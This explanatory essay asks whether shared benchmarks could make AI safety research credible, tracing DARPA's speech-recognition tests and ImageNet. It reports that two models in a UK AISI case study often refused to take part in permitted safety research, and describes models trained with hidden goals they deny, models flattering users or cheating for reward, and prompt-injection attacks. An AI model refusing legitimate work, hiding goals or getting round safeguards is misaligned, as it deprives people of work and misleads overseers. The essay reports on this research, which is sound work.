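# Can shared evaluation tasks make AI safety research credible, as benchmarks did for AI capabilities?

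## The problem of showing that safety research works

AI safety researchers try to prevent AI systems from causing harm, but they have trouble showing that they succeed. A researcher who improves a program that transcribes speech can run the old and new versions on the same recordings and report that the new one gets fewer words wrong. Anyone who doubts the claim can repeat the comparison. A researcher who claims to have made a language model (the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) safer can usually produce a number too, but other researchers often do not accept that it measures safety. Marks (2025), who works in the field, conceded in *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* that its researchers cannot tell whether their work is succeeding.

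Most AI safety papers report numerical results, but there is much less agreement on which numbers count. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) used a language model to sort the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers accepted by ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5 per cent of the total) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4 per cent). Over the whole period, 93.8 per cent of them relied on automated metrics, which a computer can calculate. Silva criticises this evidence as narrow, because about 1 per cent of the safety papers studied people and 0.8 per cent drew on systems in actual use. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) reviewed about 100 critical studies of AI tests and described the tests as "highly heterogenous and far from standardised". It cites a survey that found as many as 15 new safety datasets in the first two months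 of 2024. With so many tests, a gain on one may not convince people who prefer another.

### The parts of a shared evaluation task

A shared evaluation task, which historical sources call a "common task", is a published problem with common data and an agreed score, on which many groups test their methods. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, trace the arrangement to speech and translation research in the 1980s. They list its main elements as a public set of training data, a group of enrolled competitors, and a referee who scores their submissions. Training data are examples with the right answers attached, from which a program learns, such as recordings with transcripts for a speech recogniser. The referee keeps back further recordings as held-out test data and hides their transcripts from competitors until the scoring is over.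 A benchmark is the reusable package of task, test data and score that remains afterwards.

For speech recognition the agreed score is the word error rate. NIST's *ASR Metrics*, a summary from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives the formula:

word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) ÷ words in the reference transcript

Suppose a speaker says "the committee will meet again on the first of March", which is ten words, and the recogniser prints "the committee will meet on the fourth of March". It has deleted "again", substituted "fourth" for "first", and inserted nothing, so the word error rate is (1 + 1 + 0) ÷ 10, or 20 per cent. In a real test, the referee's software lines up each pair of texts in the way that needs the fewest corrections, adds up the errors over all the recordings, and divides by the total number of words spoken. The rate can exceed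 100 per cent if a recogniser inserts enough stray words. The referee then ranks the competitors from lowest rate to highest.

The reference transcript is the ground truth, the known right answer against which the referee scores a result. The people who produce it can make mistakes. NIST noted a word error rate of 10.3 per cent in the human-made closed captions of one collection of recordings. But people who disagree about what the speaker said can check by playing the recording again.

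The referee holds data back to guard against overfitting to the benchmark, meaning gains on a test that do not carry over to new data or to the problem the test is meant to represent. In the most blatant case, a competitor obtains the test transcripts and stores them, so its system reaches a word error rate of zero without learning anything about speech. Overfitting can also happen without cheating. A team that tries two hundred settings on the same test recordings and reports the best result has selected partly for luck, so some of its lead will disappear on new recordings.

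A score can also be accurate and still measure the wrong thing. Suppose a second recogniser transcribes the sentence about the committee as "a committee will meet again on first of March". With one substitution and one deletion, its word error rate is also 20 per cent, but someone relying on it would turn up on the right day instead of three days late, as they would with the first transcript. Word error rate is an exact count of wrong words but only a rough guide to how useful a transcript is. Speech researchers generally agree that a better score would give more weight to the words that carry the meaning, but they have not found one that suits every application.

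Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures the property it is named after. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that a "construct" is a property that, unlike a person's height, nobody can measure directly. Researchers have to infer it from indicators, and one check is whether those indicators correlate. If two tests are both meant to measure mathematical skill, a model that does well on one should tend to do well on the other.

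"Safety" is a construct of this sort, and a contested one. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53.4 per cent of the papers offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it claimed to. Most papers defined the property they meant to measure, but researchers disagree about nearly half of those definitions. The reviewers single out alignment tests for this problem and give "harmlessness" as an example. Most of the 445 benchmarks tested abilities such as reasoning or writing code, so weak evidence of validity is a problem in AI testing generally, not just in safety work.

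### What safety research has to demonstrate

Capability research is meant to make AI systems able to do more. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) uses "AI safety" for the broad effort to prevent and reduce harm from AI systems, including by organisational and legal means. It uses "AI alignment" for the narrower technical problem of keeping highly capable systems' objectives and behaviour acceptably compatible with human values, even in unfamiliar conditions or when someone is trying to make the system misbehave.

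According to Navaie, capability and alignment research need different evidence. Capability researchers show what a system can do and can accept a good average, while alignment researchers have to show what a system cannot be made to do, even in the worst case. A score of 99.9 per cent is excellent for a speech recogniser, but someone assessing a safety claim needs to examine the remaining 0.1 per cent.

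It takes many tests to show that a model very rarely fails. Suppose a model passes all of 1,000 safety tests. A model that fails three times in every thousand would do the same about 5 per cent of the time (0.997^1,000 ≈ 0.05), so by the usual statistical standard the perfect score rules out only failure rates above 0.3 per cent. Ruling out a failure rate of one in a million takes about three million tests without a failure. These calculations also assume that the tests resemble the situations the model will meet in use, and that the model behaves the same way when it is being tested.

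In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute attribute the problem mainly to a lack of direct feedback. Capability researchers train a model, measure it on a benchmark, adjust the training and repeat. The equivalent signal in alignment would be whether a released model takes harmful actions that its developers did not intend, but nobody can safely release a dangerous model to find out. Researchers instead rely on behavioural tests, measurements of a model's internal workings and trials on weaker models. They then have to judge what those results imply about the system that matters. Bowkis and colleagues call such a task "fuzzy", because it has no clear criterion of success and competent experts may disagree about the answer.

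The contrast between capability and safety research can be overstated. Capability research also needs taste and interpretation. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research*, points out that alignment researchers have quantities they can try to improve, such as how often a model flatters its user or cheats on a task to collect the reward. He thinks much of the remaining work resembles ordinary experimental science, which makes progress even though it rarely has a single number to improve. He expects the worst difficulty in what he calls conceptual research, such as identifying threats or assembling an overall case that a system is safe, where experts can only think and argue. If he is right, the lack of an accepted score hurts some parts of safety research much more than others.

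Even when a model's safety can be measured, someone has to choose which measure to report. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), an assessment with an advisory panel from 30 countries, describes "prompt injection", in which an attacker feeds a model text designed to get round its safeguards. According to developers' own figures, attackers who had ten tries succeeded about half the time. If every try had the same independent chance of working, that chance would be about 7 per cent. The developer of such a model could truthfully report either that it resisted 93 per cent of attacks or that half of attackers succeeded within ten tries. Speech researchers settled a similar choice by agreeing to count wrong words.

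### Scoring models and scoring methods

People use the word "benchmark" both for tests that compare models and for tests that compare research methods. Comparing models means running different models on the same test, while comparing methods means applying different methods to the same starting models. Raji and colleagues define a benchmark as a shared framework for comparing methods. Four years later, Eriksson and colleagues adopted that definition but changed "methods" to AI models.

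*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, tested whether four models would sabotage safety research when placed in a simulated job as a research assistant at a leading AI company. The testers found no sabotage attempts by OpenAI's GPT-5 or three Anthropic models, although two of the Anthropic models often refused to take part in research that they described as inappropriate or concerning. The institute warned that it had tried a limited set of scenarios and that a model might sabotage research only when it was highly confident of escaping notice. Subject to those limits, the result is evidence about these four models, but it does not show that any particular safety technique worked, because the companies trained the models in many ways at once.

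*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tests techniques for alignment auditing, the investigation of a model to find hidden or unintended goals and behaviours. The researchers trained 56 language models to have one of 14 worrying behaviours each, such as secret loyalty to a country, and to deny the behaviour when asked. An auditing technique does well if it uncovers the planted behaviour. Researchers call a model with a deliberate, known fault a model organism, after the fruit flies and mice used in biology. Such models are useful for testing because the correct answer is known. A high score is a result about the technique and does not certify that any commercial model is free of hidden goals.

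Testers can also use a test of models to compare training methods, by applying each method to the same starting model and comparing the resulting models' scores. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) did this for ten faults, comparing methods devised by AI agents with ideas from 28 human researchers. Even a fair comparison can inherit every weakness of the underlying test, and the paper acknowledges that its tests are only proxies for how models misbehave in real use.

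When competitors in speech recognition used the same training data, a better recogniser was good evidence of a better method. Companies now train language models on different data, with different amounts of computing power, and disclose little about either. Ranking their models on a safety test may help a customer choose between them without showing researchers what to try next.

### Who has to be convinced

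Whether safety research is credible depends on who is judging it, and four audiences matter. Funders want to know whether their money produces progress, and they can withdraw it if they stop believing that it does, as happened in speech research after the engineer John Pierce attacked the field. They need to compare projects with one another and this year's work with last year's, and a score for methods is more useful for this than a score for models.

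Other machine-learning researchers look for results they can reproduce, measured against a fair alternative. A small sample suggests that safety research has a poor record on reproducibility. Navaie checked ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. Only one person coded the papers, and with a sample of ten, the true share citing any such check could be as high as 28 per cent. Nine of the ten did discuss their limitations.

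AI companies have to decide whether a safety technique is worth its cost and the delay to a product. Marks, who works at Anthropic, wrote that good results on a standard auditing test would probably persuade him, his colleagues and researchers at rival companies to use a technique when they examine new models before release. He was proposing such a test at the time, so he had an interest in making this prediction, but he is also one of the people who would have to be persuaded.

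Governments mostly face a different decision, whether a particular system is fit to be on the market and on what conditions. They already use benchmarks to make it. Eriksson and colleagues list where the European Union's AI Act relies on them, including its rules on accuracy and robustness for high-risk systems and its classification of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". There is less evidence about the safeguards themselves. Bengio and colleagues found important gaps in knowledge about how well safeguards work in the real world, partly because rapid development leaves little time for realistic tests. A few months later, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still described safeguards as varying in how effective they are and how well that has been proven.

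A result that convinces one of these audiences may not convince another. An auditing technique should impress a machine-learning researcher if it finds more planted faults than its rivals in a test that anyone can rerun. A regulator assessing a new model would still want to know what the technique found in that model and whether it missed anything. Shared evaluation tasks convinced sceptics of speech recognition, and later of a new approach to image recognition. The question is whether they can also make safety research credible, and to which audiences.

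## How tests restored funding for speech recognition

Machine translation lost its American funding before speech recognition did. The first public demonstration of a translation program, in 1954, set off a boom that ended in 1966 with the sobering findings of the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), according to *Commercial Applications of Natural Language Processing* (Church and Rau, 1995). John Pierce, an executive at Bell Labs, the telephone company's research laboratory, chaired the committee, which reported to the US National Academy of Sciences. He had supervised the team that built the first transistor. ALPAC thought that machine translations were poor and that the science of language should come before the engineering. It still recommended funding research, but spending "hardheadedly" on realistic and fairly short-term goals. Funders inferred a more negative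 message than the report stated, according to *Why Human Language Technology (almost) works*, by the University of Pennsylvania linguist Liberman (2015). American funding for machine translation fell to zero for more than 20 years.

Pierce was blunter about speech recognition. In "Whither Speech Recognition?", a 1969 letter to the *Journal of the Acoustical Society of America*, he argued that people understand speech partly by guessing from what they know of the language and the subject. A machine that could type whatever anyone said would therefore need a native speaker's intelligence and knowledge of English. He also complained that the typical researcher spent a lot of time and money on an elaborate system that did very little or failed for obscure reasons, and that nobody learned anything clear from it: "The work has been an experience, not an experiment." He compared the field's appeal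 to funders with that of schemes for turning water into gasoline, and accused researchers of attracting money with glamour and deceit.

Only a working recogniser could refute Pierce's prediction about what machines would need. Researchers could have answered his complaint about evidence much sooner by changing how they tested their systems, but they took nearly twenty years to do so. Furui (2015), in an essay also called *Whither Speech Recognition?*, says that Pierce's view stopped speech recognition research at Bell Labs for several years, until a visiting scientist from the Japanese telephone company NTT restarted it.

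The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds speculative research for the US military, made the next attempt. Its Speech Understanding Research project ran from 1972 to 1975, according to Liberman. The researchers more or less accepted Pierce's premise that recognition requires understanding, and they used the artificial intelligence of the time to try to build programs that understood speech almost as well as a native speaker. Funders judged the project a failure and ended it. Liberman says there was no American research funding for speech recognition or machine translation between 1975 and 1986. He must mean public funding, because companies such as IBM continued their work.

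### Who brought the money back

In the usual account, Charles Wayne, an official on loan to DARPA from the National Security Agency, revived the funding. Liberman says that in 1985 Wayne designed a speech programme to answer Pierce's charges. A neutral agency would score every system on the same recordings with an objective measure, which would protect funders against glamour and deceit. Participants would also have to explain their methods to DARPA and to one another when presenting their results, so that everyone learned from each test. Church and Hestness (2019), in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation*, also credit Wayne and believe that no other kind of programme could have won support in America at the time. In *Datasets*, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2021) add that Wayne enlisted the government's standards laboratory to create the shared data.

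Documents from the time fit this account only in part. Baumann (1986), describing a DARPA workshop held that February in Palo Alto in its proceedings, *Speech Recognition*, names Commander Allen Sears as manager of the speech programme and does not mention Wayne. At the end of the workshop, Sears announced that David Pallett of the National Bureau of Standards (renamed NIST in 1988) would manage performance evaluation and data collection. The bureau therefore already had this role under Sears.

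Other accounts credit Fred Jelinek, who led IBM's research on speech recognition. He attended the workshop too, but as one of four guest reviewers. Baumann writes that Jelinek warned the teams they would have to accept the best techniques no matter who invented them, but does not mention him designing a test.

Pallett also has a good claim to credit for the test procedure. In *Test Procedures for the March 1987 DARPA Benchmark Tests*, Pallett (1987) traces it to a DARPA planning draft of December 1985 and to talks with research groups the following summer, and says that it followed a model in a paper he had published in 1985. In a passage from the 1985 paper that Liberman quotes, Pallett wrote that nobody could yet specify a definitive test of a speech recogniser, but that well-documented tests on widely available recordings would allow useful comparisons and, to a limited extent, predict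 performance.

Most likely, Pallett worked out the procedure, Sears put him in charge of it, and Wayne made it the basis of DARPA's speech research for years afterwards. Liberman and Wayne later published their own history in AAAI's magazine. AAAI summarises it as crediting "DARPA's Common Task Method" along with strong multiyear funding, larger collections of data and faster computers.

The dates also count against the claim that test results restored the funding. Nine organisations presented work at the February 1986 workshop, more than a year before anyone had a result from a shared test. DARPA was by then spending heavily on AI through Strategic Computing, which ran from 1983 to 1993 and, according to Gwern's *ARPA and SCI*, also covered chips, supercomputers and self-driving vehicles. The planning draft that Pallett cites belonged to this programme. A promise of rigorous testing may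 well have helped to get speech research included, but the results can only have helped to keep the money coming. Church and Liberman, who make the strongest claims for Wayne, also admire him, and Liberman directed the consortium that distributes much of the data for such tests.

### How the tests worked

In June and July 1986 Pallett discussed drafts of the procedure with Carnegie Mellon University, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Texas Instruments and two smaller companies, BBN and Dragon Systems. They settled on a task called Resource Management, which was to transcribe spoken questions and commands about naval ships, using a vocabulary of about 1,000 words. BBN wrote the sentences, which averaged about eight words, and Texas Instruments recorded people reading them aloud.

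The organisers then set aside about half of the recordings for training and split the rest into a development set and an evaluation set. Each of these two sets had 1,200 recorded sentences for speaker-dependent systems, which are trained on the voice of the person they will transcribe, and another 1,200 for speaker-independent systems, which must transcribe people whose voices they were not trained on. In the mature form of the method, as Liberman describes it, researchers get the training and development sets at the start and can test their systems on the development set as often as they like, while the evaluation set is held back for the official test.

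NIST had trouble getting the data to researchers. According to its own account, *Information Technology Measurement and Testing Activities at NIST*, it first sent out speech recordings on magnetic tapes that were often unreadable, then tried video cassettes and digital audio tape before settling on CD-ROMs.

Next, everyone had to agree on what counted as a word. BBN's program printed "San Diego" as two words, but the standard word list had it as one, so a correct answer could lose marks. Carnegie Mellon's program printed "CITRUS-1" when it recognised one of two pronunciations of "citrus". *Selected Test Material, Test and Scoring Procedures* (Pallett, 1988) describes a standard spelling for every word and rulings on harder cases. From June 1988, for example, a system could confuse two words that sound the same without penalty, but only when tested without a grammar to help it choose between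 them.

In the first round, in March 1987, each site scored itself with its own software. Pallett's laboratory then combined the best features of several sites' programs into a standard scorer and distributed it for the October round. The sites still ran the tests on their own computers and reported the results, so the laboratory relied partly on their honesty. They also had to submit the transcripts their systems produced, so the laboratory could check the scores.

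Even the scoring formula caused arguments. Melvyn Hunt, a researcher in Ottawa, showed that counting the fewest corrections needed to fix a recogniser's output understates the errors of a very bad recogniser, because some of its wrong words line up with right ones by luck. In one of his simulations, the recogniser had left out 26.9 per cent of the words, but the scorer reported 0.16 per cent. For a good recogniser, the difference was less than a tenth of a percentage point. Pallett published the criticism alongside the scoring rules.

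In the last step, the groups met to present their scores and explain how they had obtained them. Pallett's rules required them to document their hardware, the design of the system and its grammar, which is a set of limits on which words may follow which. Rivals could learn very little from an error rate without knowing the grammar. With no grammar, a recogniser had to consider about 1,000 possibilities for each word. The standard grammar that Pallett required from June 1988 cut this to the equivalent of about 60.

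### The tests of 1987 and 1988

The groups disagreed about how to build a recogniser. A team at Carnegie Mellon relied on human expertise, as its paper in Baumann's proceedings describes. To teach the program the sound "t", the researchers printed pictures of hundreds of examples and sorted them into piles, such as "aspirated t" and "short t". They studied the piles to find the features that distinguished one sound from another, wrote programs to measure those features, and drew the boundaries between sounds by hand on a computer screen. People usually call this approach rule-based, although the program attached probabilities to its answers. The team thought the great advantage of the approach was that they could look at the pictures of any sound the program got wrong, understand why, and correct the error.

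BBN and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory used hidden Markov models, which represent speech as a sequence of unseen states, roughly the successive sounds of a word. Each state has some probability of leading to another and of producing a particular stretch of audio. Engineers estimate these probabilities from transcribed recordings, and the program then looks for the words most likely to have produced a new recording.

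Pallett's papers list these entrants:

| Round | Entrants | Recorded test sentences |
|---|---|---|
| March 1987 | BBN; Carnegie Mellon's rule-based system, ANGEL, about a month later | 100 for each, from different speakers |
| October 1987 | BBN; Carnegie Mellon | 200 for speaker-dependent systems, 160 for speaker-independent ones |
| Spring 1988 | Lincoln Laboratory; SPHINX, a hidden Markov system from Carnegie Mellon | 150 for SPHINX, all from the 1987 tests |
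| June 1988 | Several sites | The same 300 for every system |

In the first round, BBN's system had trained on the voices of its four test speakers, while ANGEL had to transcribe ten speakers it had not trained on, so nobody could tell from their scores which method was better. The test sentences were not fully secret either. They came from a list of 2,200 that both sites already had, and Pallett acknowledged that in some cases the sites had fitted their grammars to the whole list, including the test sentences. His rules forbade tuning a system by running it repeatedly on the test recordings, but they allowed so many exceptions for comparing techniques that he expected the recordings to be of limited use afterwards.

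Both sites' systems also had to transcribe sentences that visitors read into a microphone. In March 1987 they got through only three to five sentences in half an hour. Pallett's later summary of the two 1987 rounds gives the usual response time as 30 seconds or less, so the systems had presumably become much faster by October. Their error rates on visitors' speech were similar to those on the recordings, but higher than those for some of the practised speakers in the sites' own demonstrations. A funder who had seen only the demonstrations would have overestimated the systems, much as Pierce had feared. The organisers dropped the live tests in 1988 because they took too much effort.

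The best systems in October 1987 recognised about 96 per cent of the words correctly, but they also inserted words nobody had said, which brought the word error rate to about 6.5 per cent. Results without a grammar were far worse, with as few as about 20 per cent of the words correct and so many insertions that the error rate reached roughly 155 per cent. Pallett did not say which systems these were. With at most 200 test sentences, or about 1,700 words, chance alone could also shift an error rate of 6.5 per cent by some 1.2 percentage points in either direction, so a narrow lead would not have shown that one system was better.

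The organisers fixed several of these problems for June 1988. They raised the number of sentences to 300 and gave the same ones to speaker-dependent and speaker-independent systems. They had noticed that eight of the twelve test speakers also appeared in material that some groups might use for training, so researchers met in May and agreed on a standard training set of 72 other speakers. They held the evaluation set back for later rounds. They needed about 15 months and three official rounds to reach something close to the procedure Liberman describes.

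These scores are weak evidence that hidden Markov models had won. The list of entrants is better evidence, because Carnegie Mellon, the home of the rule-based system, was reporting results for a hidden Markov system by April 1988. BBN, Lincoln Laboratory and IBM had all adopted the statistical approach before the tests, but Liberman thinks the tests favoured it. He argues that when every program has to interpret the same ambiguous recordings, choosing between interpretations becomes a kind of gambling game, and a method that calculates the odds has an advantage. Statistical methods also improve with more data, and the programme kept supplying it. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) puts more weight on DARPA's power. It argues that DARPA had the authority and money to make shared tests the norm in AI research, and so helped move the field from hand-written rules towards machine learning.

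It took longer to notice that the tests underrepresented some groups of speakers. Seven of the ten strangers whom ANGEL had to transcribe were men, and at least nine had university degrees. TIMIT, a larger collection of recordings that DARPA paid for under the same programme, has 630 speakers, most of them employees of Texas Instruments. Barocas and his co-authors calculate that about 92 per cent of them were white, and find it unsurprising that early recognisers worked less well for other groups. A low error rate on these recordings was good evidence about people who spoke like the company's staff, but weaker evidence about others.

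### How researchers' habits changed

Many researchers disliked the scheme at first. Liberman recalls them complaining that it was like being back in first grade, where "you're told exactly what to do" and then tested over and over. Sceptics who shared Pierce's view thought the project was hopeless and that measuring it would not change that.

Much of the resistance faded because researchers found the tests useful. The scoring software was public and automatic, so a researcher could change one part of a recogniser, run it on the development recordings and see within hours whether the error rate had fallen. Liberman says that researchers who had objected to official tests twice a year began testing themselves every hour. He probably exaggerates a little, but they did begin testing more often. Most of the improvements were small, and a gain of 1 per cent was cause for celebration. Nobody could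 have detected gains this small from the demonstrations that Pierce ridiculed.

The scores also gave officials something to show their superiors. Barocas and his co-authors quote the computer scientist Kenneth Church as saying that Wayne's approach made it easy to graph progress, and that the graphs helped to sell the research to sponsors. Liberman writes in the Language Log post *Reproducible Science at AAAS 2011* (2011) that the method began as insurance against fraud and turned out to be a very good way of getting researchers to communicate.

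Liberman says that many groups without funding also joined because taking part had become so valuable. In the text-retrieval evaluations that NIST started in 1992, for example, every group searched the same large collection of documents for the same list of requests, and human assessors judged whether the documents each group found were relevant. A university team could not have afforded to collect all those documents and judgements, but by entering it could use them, compare itself with the best groups in the field and learn how the winners had done it.

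Liberman measures the change by comparing two conferences. At the first Conference on Applied Natural Language Processing, in 1983, none of the 34 presentations used a published dataset or a formal measure of performance. At the 2010 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, all 274 used published data and evaluation methods, except for a few that introduced new ones. The comparison is not quite fair, since the 1983 conference was new and focused on applications, while the 2010 one was a research society's 48th annual meeting. Much else had also changed in 27 years, including the cost of storing and sharing data. Still, a change from none to nearly all is too large to be explained by the choice of conferences. By 2010 researchers were running shared tests on many other problems, from translating text by machine to recognizing objects in photographs.

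## How ImageNet changed research on images

Researchers in computer vision, the study of how machines can interpret pictures, already shared a popular benchmark in the 1990s. This benchmark, MNIST, is a collection of small images of handwritten digits, and the task is to identify each digit. Burges, Cortes and LeCun made it from data that NIST had released. Barocas and colleagues recount that NIST's training digits came from 2,000 employees of the US Census Bureau and its test digits from 500 high school students, so a program would have been trained on adults' handwriting and tested on teenagers'. MNIST's creators mixed the two groups' digits before splitting them again into training and test sets. The usual version has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images.

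No one officially checked results on MNIST, but LeCun kept an informal table of them on his website. In February 1999 the simplest method in the table got 12 per cent of the test digits wrong, and the best, a combination of several neural networks, got 0.7 per cent wrong. A neural network is a program made of layers of simple units, loosely inspired by brain cells, and training adjusts the strength of the connections between them. The best support vector machine, a rival method that looks for the widest gap between categories of examples, got 0.8 per cent wrong. The difference between the two, 70 errors against 80 out of 10,000 digits, could easily be luck.

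Neural networks then became less popular, even though they did well on this test. According to *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, a sociological history of AI research (Koch and Peterson, 2024), the networks were slow to train and needed a lot of tuning, and by the early 2000s most researchers preferred other methods. Vision researchers also considered tidy digits a toy problem, so a good score on MNIST did little to convince them that a neural network could recognise a dog in a photograph.

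### Building a harder test

ImageNet, which Fei-Fei Li's research group released in 2009, was meant to cover most of the nouns in English. The researchers took its categories from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning and arranges them in a hierarchy. For each category, they queried several image search engines, translating the words into languages such as Chinese and Italian to find more pictures. They then paid people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, to check whether each picture matched its category. About 49,000 people in 167 countries did this work, according to Barocas and colleagues.

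Several people voted on whether each picture belonged in its category. Narrow categories such as "Burmese cat" are harder to recognise than broad ones such as "cat", so the group first had at least ten people vote on a sample from each category, and used their level of agreement to decide how many votes the remaining pictures needed. By August 2014 ImageNet had 14,197,122 pictures in 21,841 categories, according to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014), the organisers' account of the annual contest that began in 2010.

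The contest used 1,000 of these categories, chosen so that none contained another. From 2012 it had 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images for teams to check their progress, and 100,000 test images. PASCAL VOC, the older European contest that the organisers used as their model, had 20 categories and 21,738 images in 2012. The procedure resembled the one speech researchers had settled on by 1988, except that teams sent their answers to a central server instead of scoring themselves. The organisers published the 2010 test labels afterwards but kept those for later years secret.

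The categories were peculiar. In 2012 the organisers replaced 90 of them with dog breeds to test whether programs could tell very similar things apart. This brought the number of breeds to about 120. Barocas and colleagues found only three categories of person: groom, baseball player and scuba diver. The labels were accurate. When the organisers checked 1,500 test images by hand, they found five mistakes.

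Each image had only one label, however, even if it showed several things. A photograph labelled "strawberry" might also contain an apple, and a program that answered "apple" would not really be wrong. The organisers therefore let a program give five answers for each image and counted it as correct if any of them matched the label. The top-5 error is the percentage of test images for which none of the five matched. Random guessing would give a top-5 error of 99.5 per cent, and one team scored exactly that in 2014. The organisers also tried allowing only one answer, and a score that penalised confusing a dog with a ship more than confusing two breeds of dog. All three scores ranked the entries in the same order, so the organisers kept the top-5 error.

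### The 2012 result

Russakovsky and colleagues report these top-5 errors for the best two teams each year, counting only programs that had trained on the contest's own data:

| Year | Winner | Error (%) | Runner-up | Error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC and two universities | 28.2 | Xerox | 33.6 |
| 2011 | Xerox | 25.8 | Amsterdam and Trento | 31.0 |
| 2012 | Toronto | 16.4 | Tokyo | 26.2 |
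| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7 | Singapore | 13.0 |
| 2014 | Google | 6.7 | Oxford | 7.3 |

The winners in 2010 and 2011 used features that people had designed. Their programs summarised each patch of an image with a formula, for example by recording the directions of the edges in it, and a statistical method then learned which summaries went with which category. Both sides in this dispute used statistics, unlike in the speech contests of 1987 and 1988, but they disagreed about whether a program could also learn the features itself.

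The Toronto team's program learned which visual patterns to look for. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) describes a network of eight layers with 60 million adjustable numbers. In the first five layers, small filters slide across the image and respond to patterns. Training sets the filters, and those in the first layer came to detect edges and patches of colour without being programmed to. The team trained the network for five or six days on two graphics processing units (GPUs), chips designed for video games that do many calculations at once.

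A network this large could memorise much of its training data, even with 1.2 million images. To prevent this, the team trained it on shifted and mirrored copies of the images. They also used dropout, switching off a random half of the units in two layers at each training step so that no unit could depend on particular others.

In a prologue they wrote about four years later, the three researchers said their network had "almost halved the error rate". This slightly overstates the improvement, because it compares Tokyo's 26.2 per cent with the 15.3 per cent of a Toronto entry that had also trained on about 15 million images from the full ImageNet collection. On the same training data as everyone else, Toronto averaged the predictions of five networks and had an error rate of 16.4 per cent, a reduction of 37 per cent. A single network had an error rate of 18.2 per cent.

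Even so, the 2012 gain was much larger than the previous one and came from a different method. Between 2010 and 2011 the winning error had fallen by 2.4 percentage points. In 2012 Tokyo's program, the best with hand-designed features, did slightly worse than the previous year's winner, perhaps partly because the images included so many dogs. Toronto's neural network was almost ten points ahead of it. Luck could not explain the gap, since with 100,000 test images the organisers calculated 99.9 per cent confidence intervals of 16.0 to 16.8 per cent for Toronto's error and 25.7 to 26.7 per cent for Tokyo's. Better training data could not explain it either, because both teams had the same images.

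The Toronto network had also beaten the best published result on the 2010 test images, with an error rate of 17.0 per cent against 25.7 per cent. That is weaker evidence, because the 2010 labels were public and the team ran most of its experiments on that version.

### How the sceptics changed their minds

Krizhevsky and colleagues recall that, before they won the ImageNet competition, the leading vision conference had rejected a paper by LeCun because it used neural networks and so gave no insight into how to design a vision system. This account comes from the winners, but some of their opponents have also left evidence.

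*Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation* (Girshick, Donahue and colleagues, 2013) reports that researchers at the 2012 contest's workshop "vigorously debated" the result. The main question was whether it would carry over to PASCAL VOC, where a program had to find and name every object of 20 kinds in a photograph, including small ones in cluttered scenes. Progress on that task had been slow since 2010. Jitendra Malik of the University of California, Berkeley, one of the paper's four authors, had been a sceptic. By his own account, he had told Hinton that vision researchers would be convinced only by results on the real-world datasets they used.

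The Berkeley team settled the question by experiment. They trained a copy of the Toronto network on ImageNet and then trained it further on the much smaller PASCAL collection. In each new photograph, their system picked out about 2,000 regions that might contain an object. The network converted each region into a list of 4,096 numbers, and a simple classifier for each category used those numbers to test whether the region showed an object of that category.

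The task is scored by mean average precision, which falls when a program misses objects or reports ones that are not there. On the 2010 test, the new system scored 53.7 per cent. An older system that picked regions the same way but used hand-designed features scored 35.1 per cent, and the best system on the public leaderboard scored 40.4 per cent. The team made its design choices on a different year's data and submitted results to the test server only once for each of two versions of the system, which limited the risk of overfitting.

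The comparison was not entirely even, because the new system had learned from over a million ImageNet pictures that the older ones had not used. But the success did transfer to a harder task, which answered the sceptics' question.

Other groups quickly switched to deep neural networks. Of the six teams that Russakovsky and colleagues list for 2012, only Toronto's used one. In 2013 the contest attracted 24 teams, more than in the previous three years combined, and the vast majority of entries used deep convolutional networks. In 2014 there were 36 teams, and almost all of them used such networks. These figures probably exaggerate the change in the field as a whole, because researchers with no faith in neural networks may have chosen not to enter. But some entrants did switch. Oxford's group came third in 2012 with hand-designed features and second in 2014 with a neural network of up to 19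 layers.

Error rates kept falling after that. In 2015 the winner's error rate was 3.57 per cent, compared with roughly 5 per cent for a trained person, according to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026). The organisers retired the classification contest after 2017, when the winning error rate was 2.25 per cent.

### Data, chips or the contest?

In *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Moritz Hardt writes that ImageNet was "inseparable" from the revolution in deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers. It is hard to determine how much credit the contest deserves, because ImageNet was both the data the network learned from and the test it passed.

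The idea behind the winning network was old. Koch and Peterson call its design nearly identical to one that LeCun published in 1989, but with 60 million adjustable numbers instead of about 10,000. Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote that the size of their network was limited mainly by the memory of their chips and how long they were willing to wait, and they later called ImageNet the "essential missing ingredient". Girshick and colleagues say they began with ImageNet because PASCAL had too few labelled images to train a large network. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* says the boom also required the software that Nvidia released to let people use its graphics chips for other purposes.

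Data and chips cannot fully explain the 2012 result, though, because the losing teams could use them too. They had the same training images, and the Amsterdam team had already used a GPU to train the system that won a related ImageNet task in 2011. Koch and Peterson argue that other methods could not make as much use of the data or the chips. That fits the results, although nobody has shown how well the older methods would have done with the same effort and computing power.

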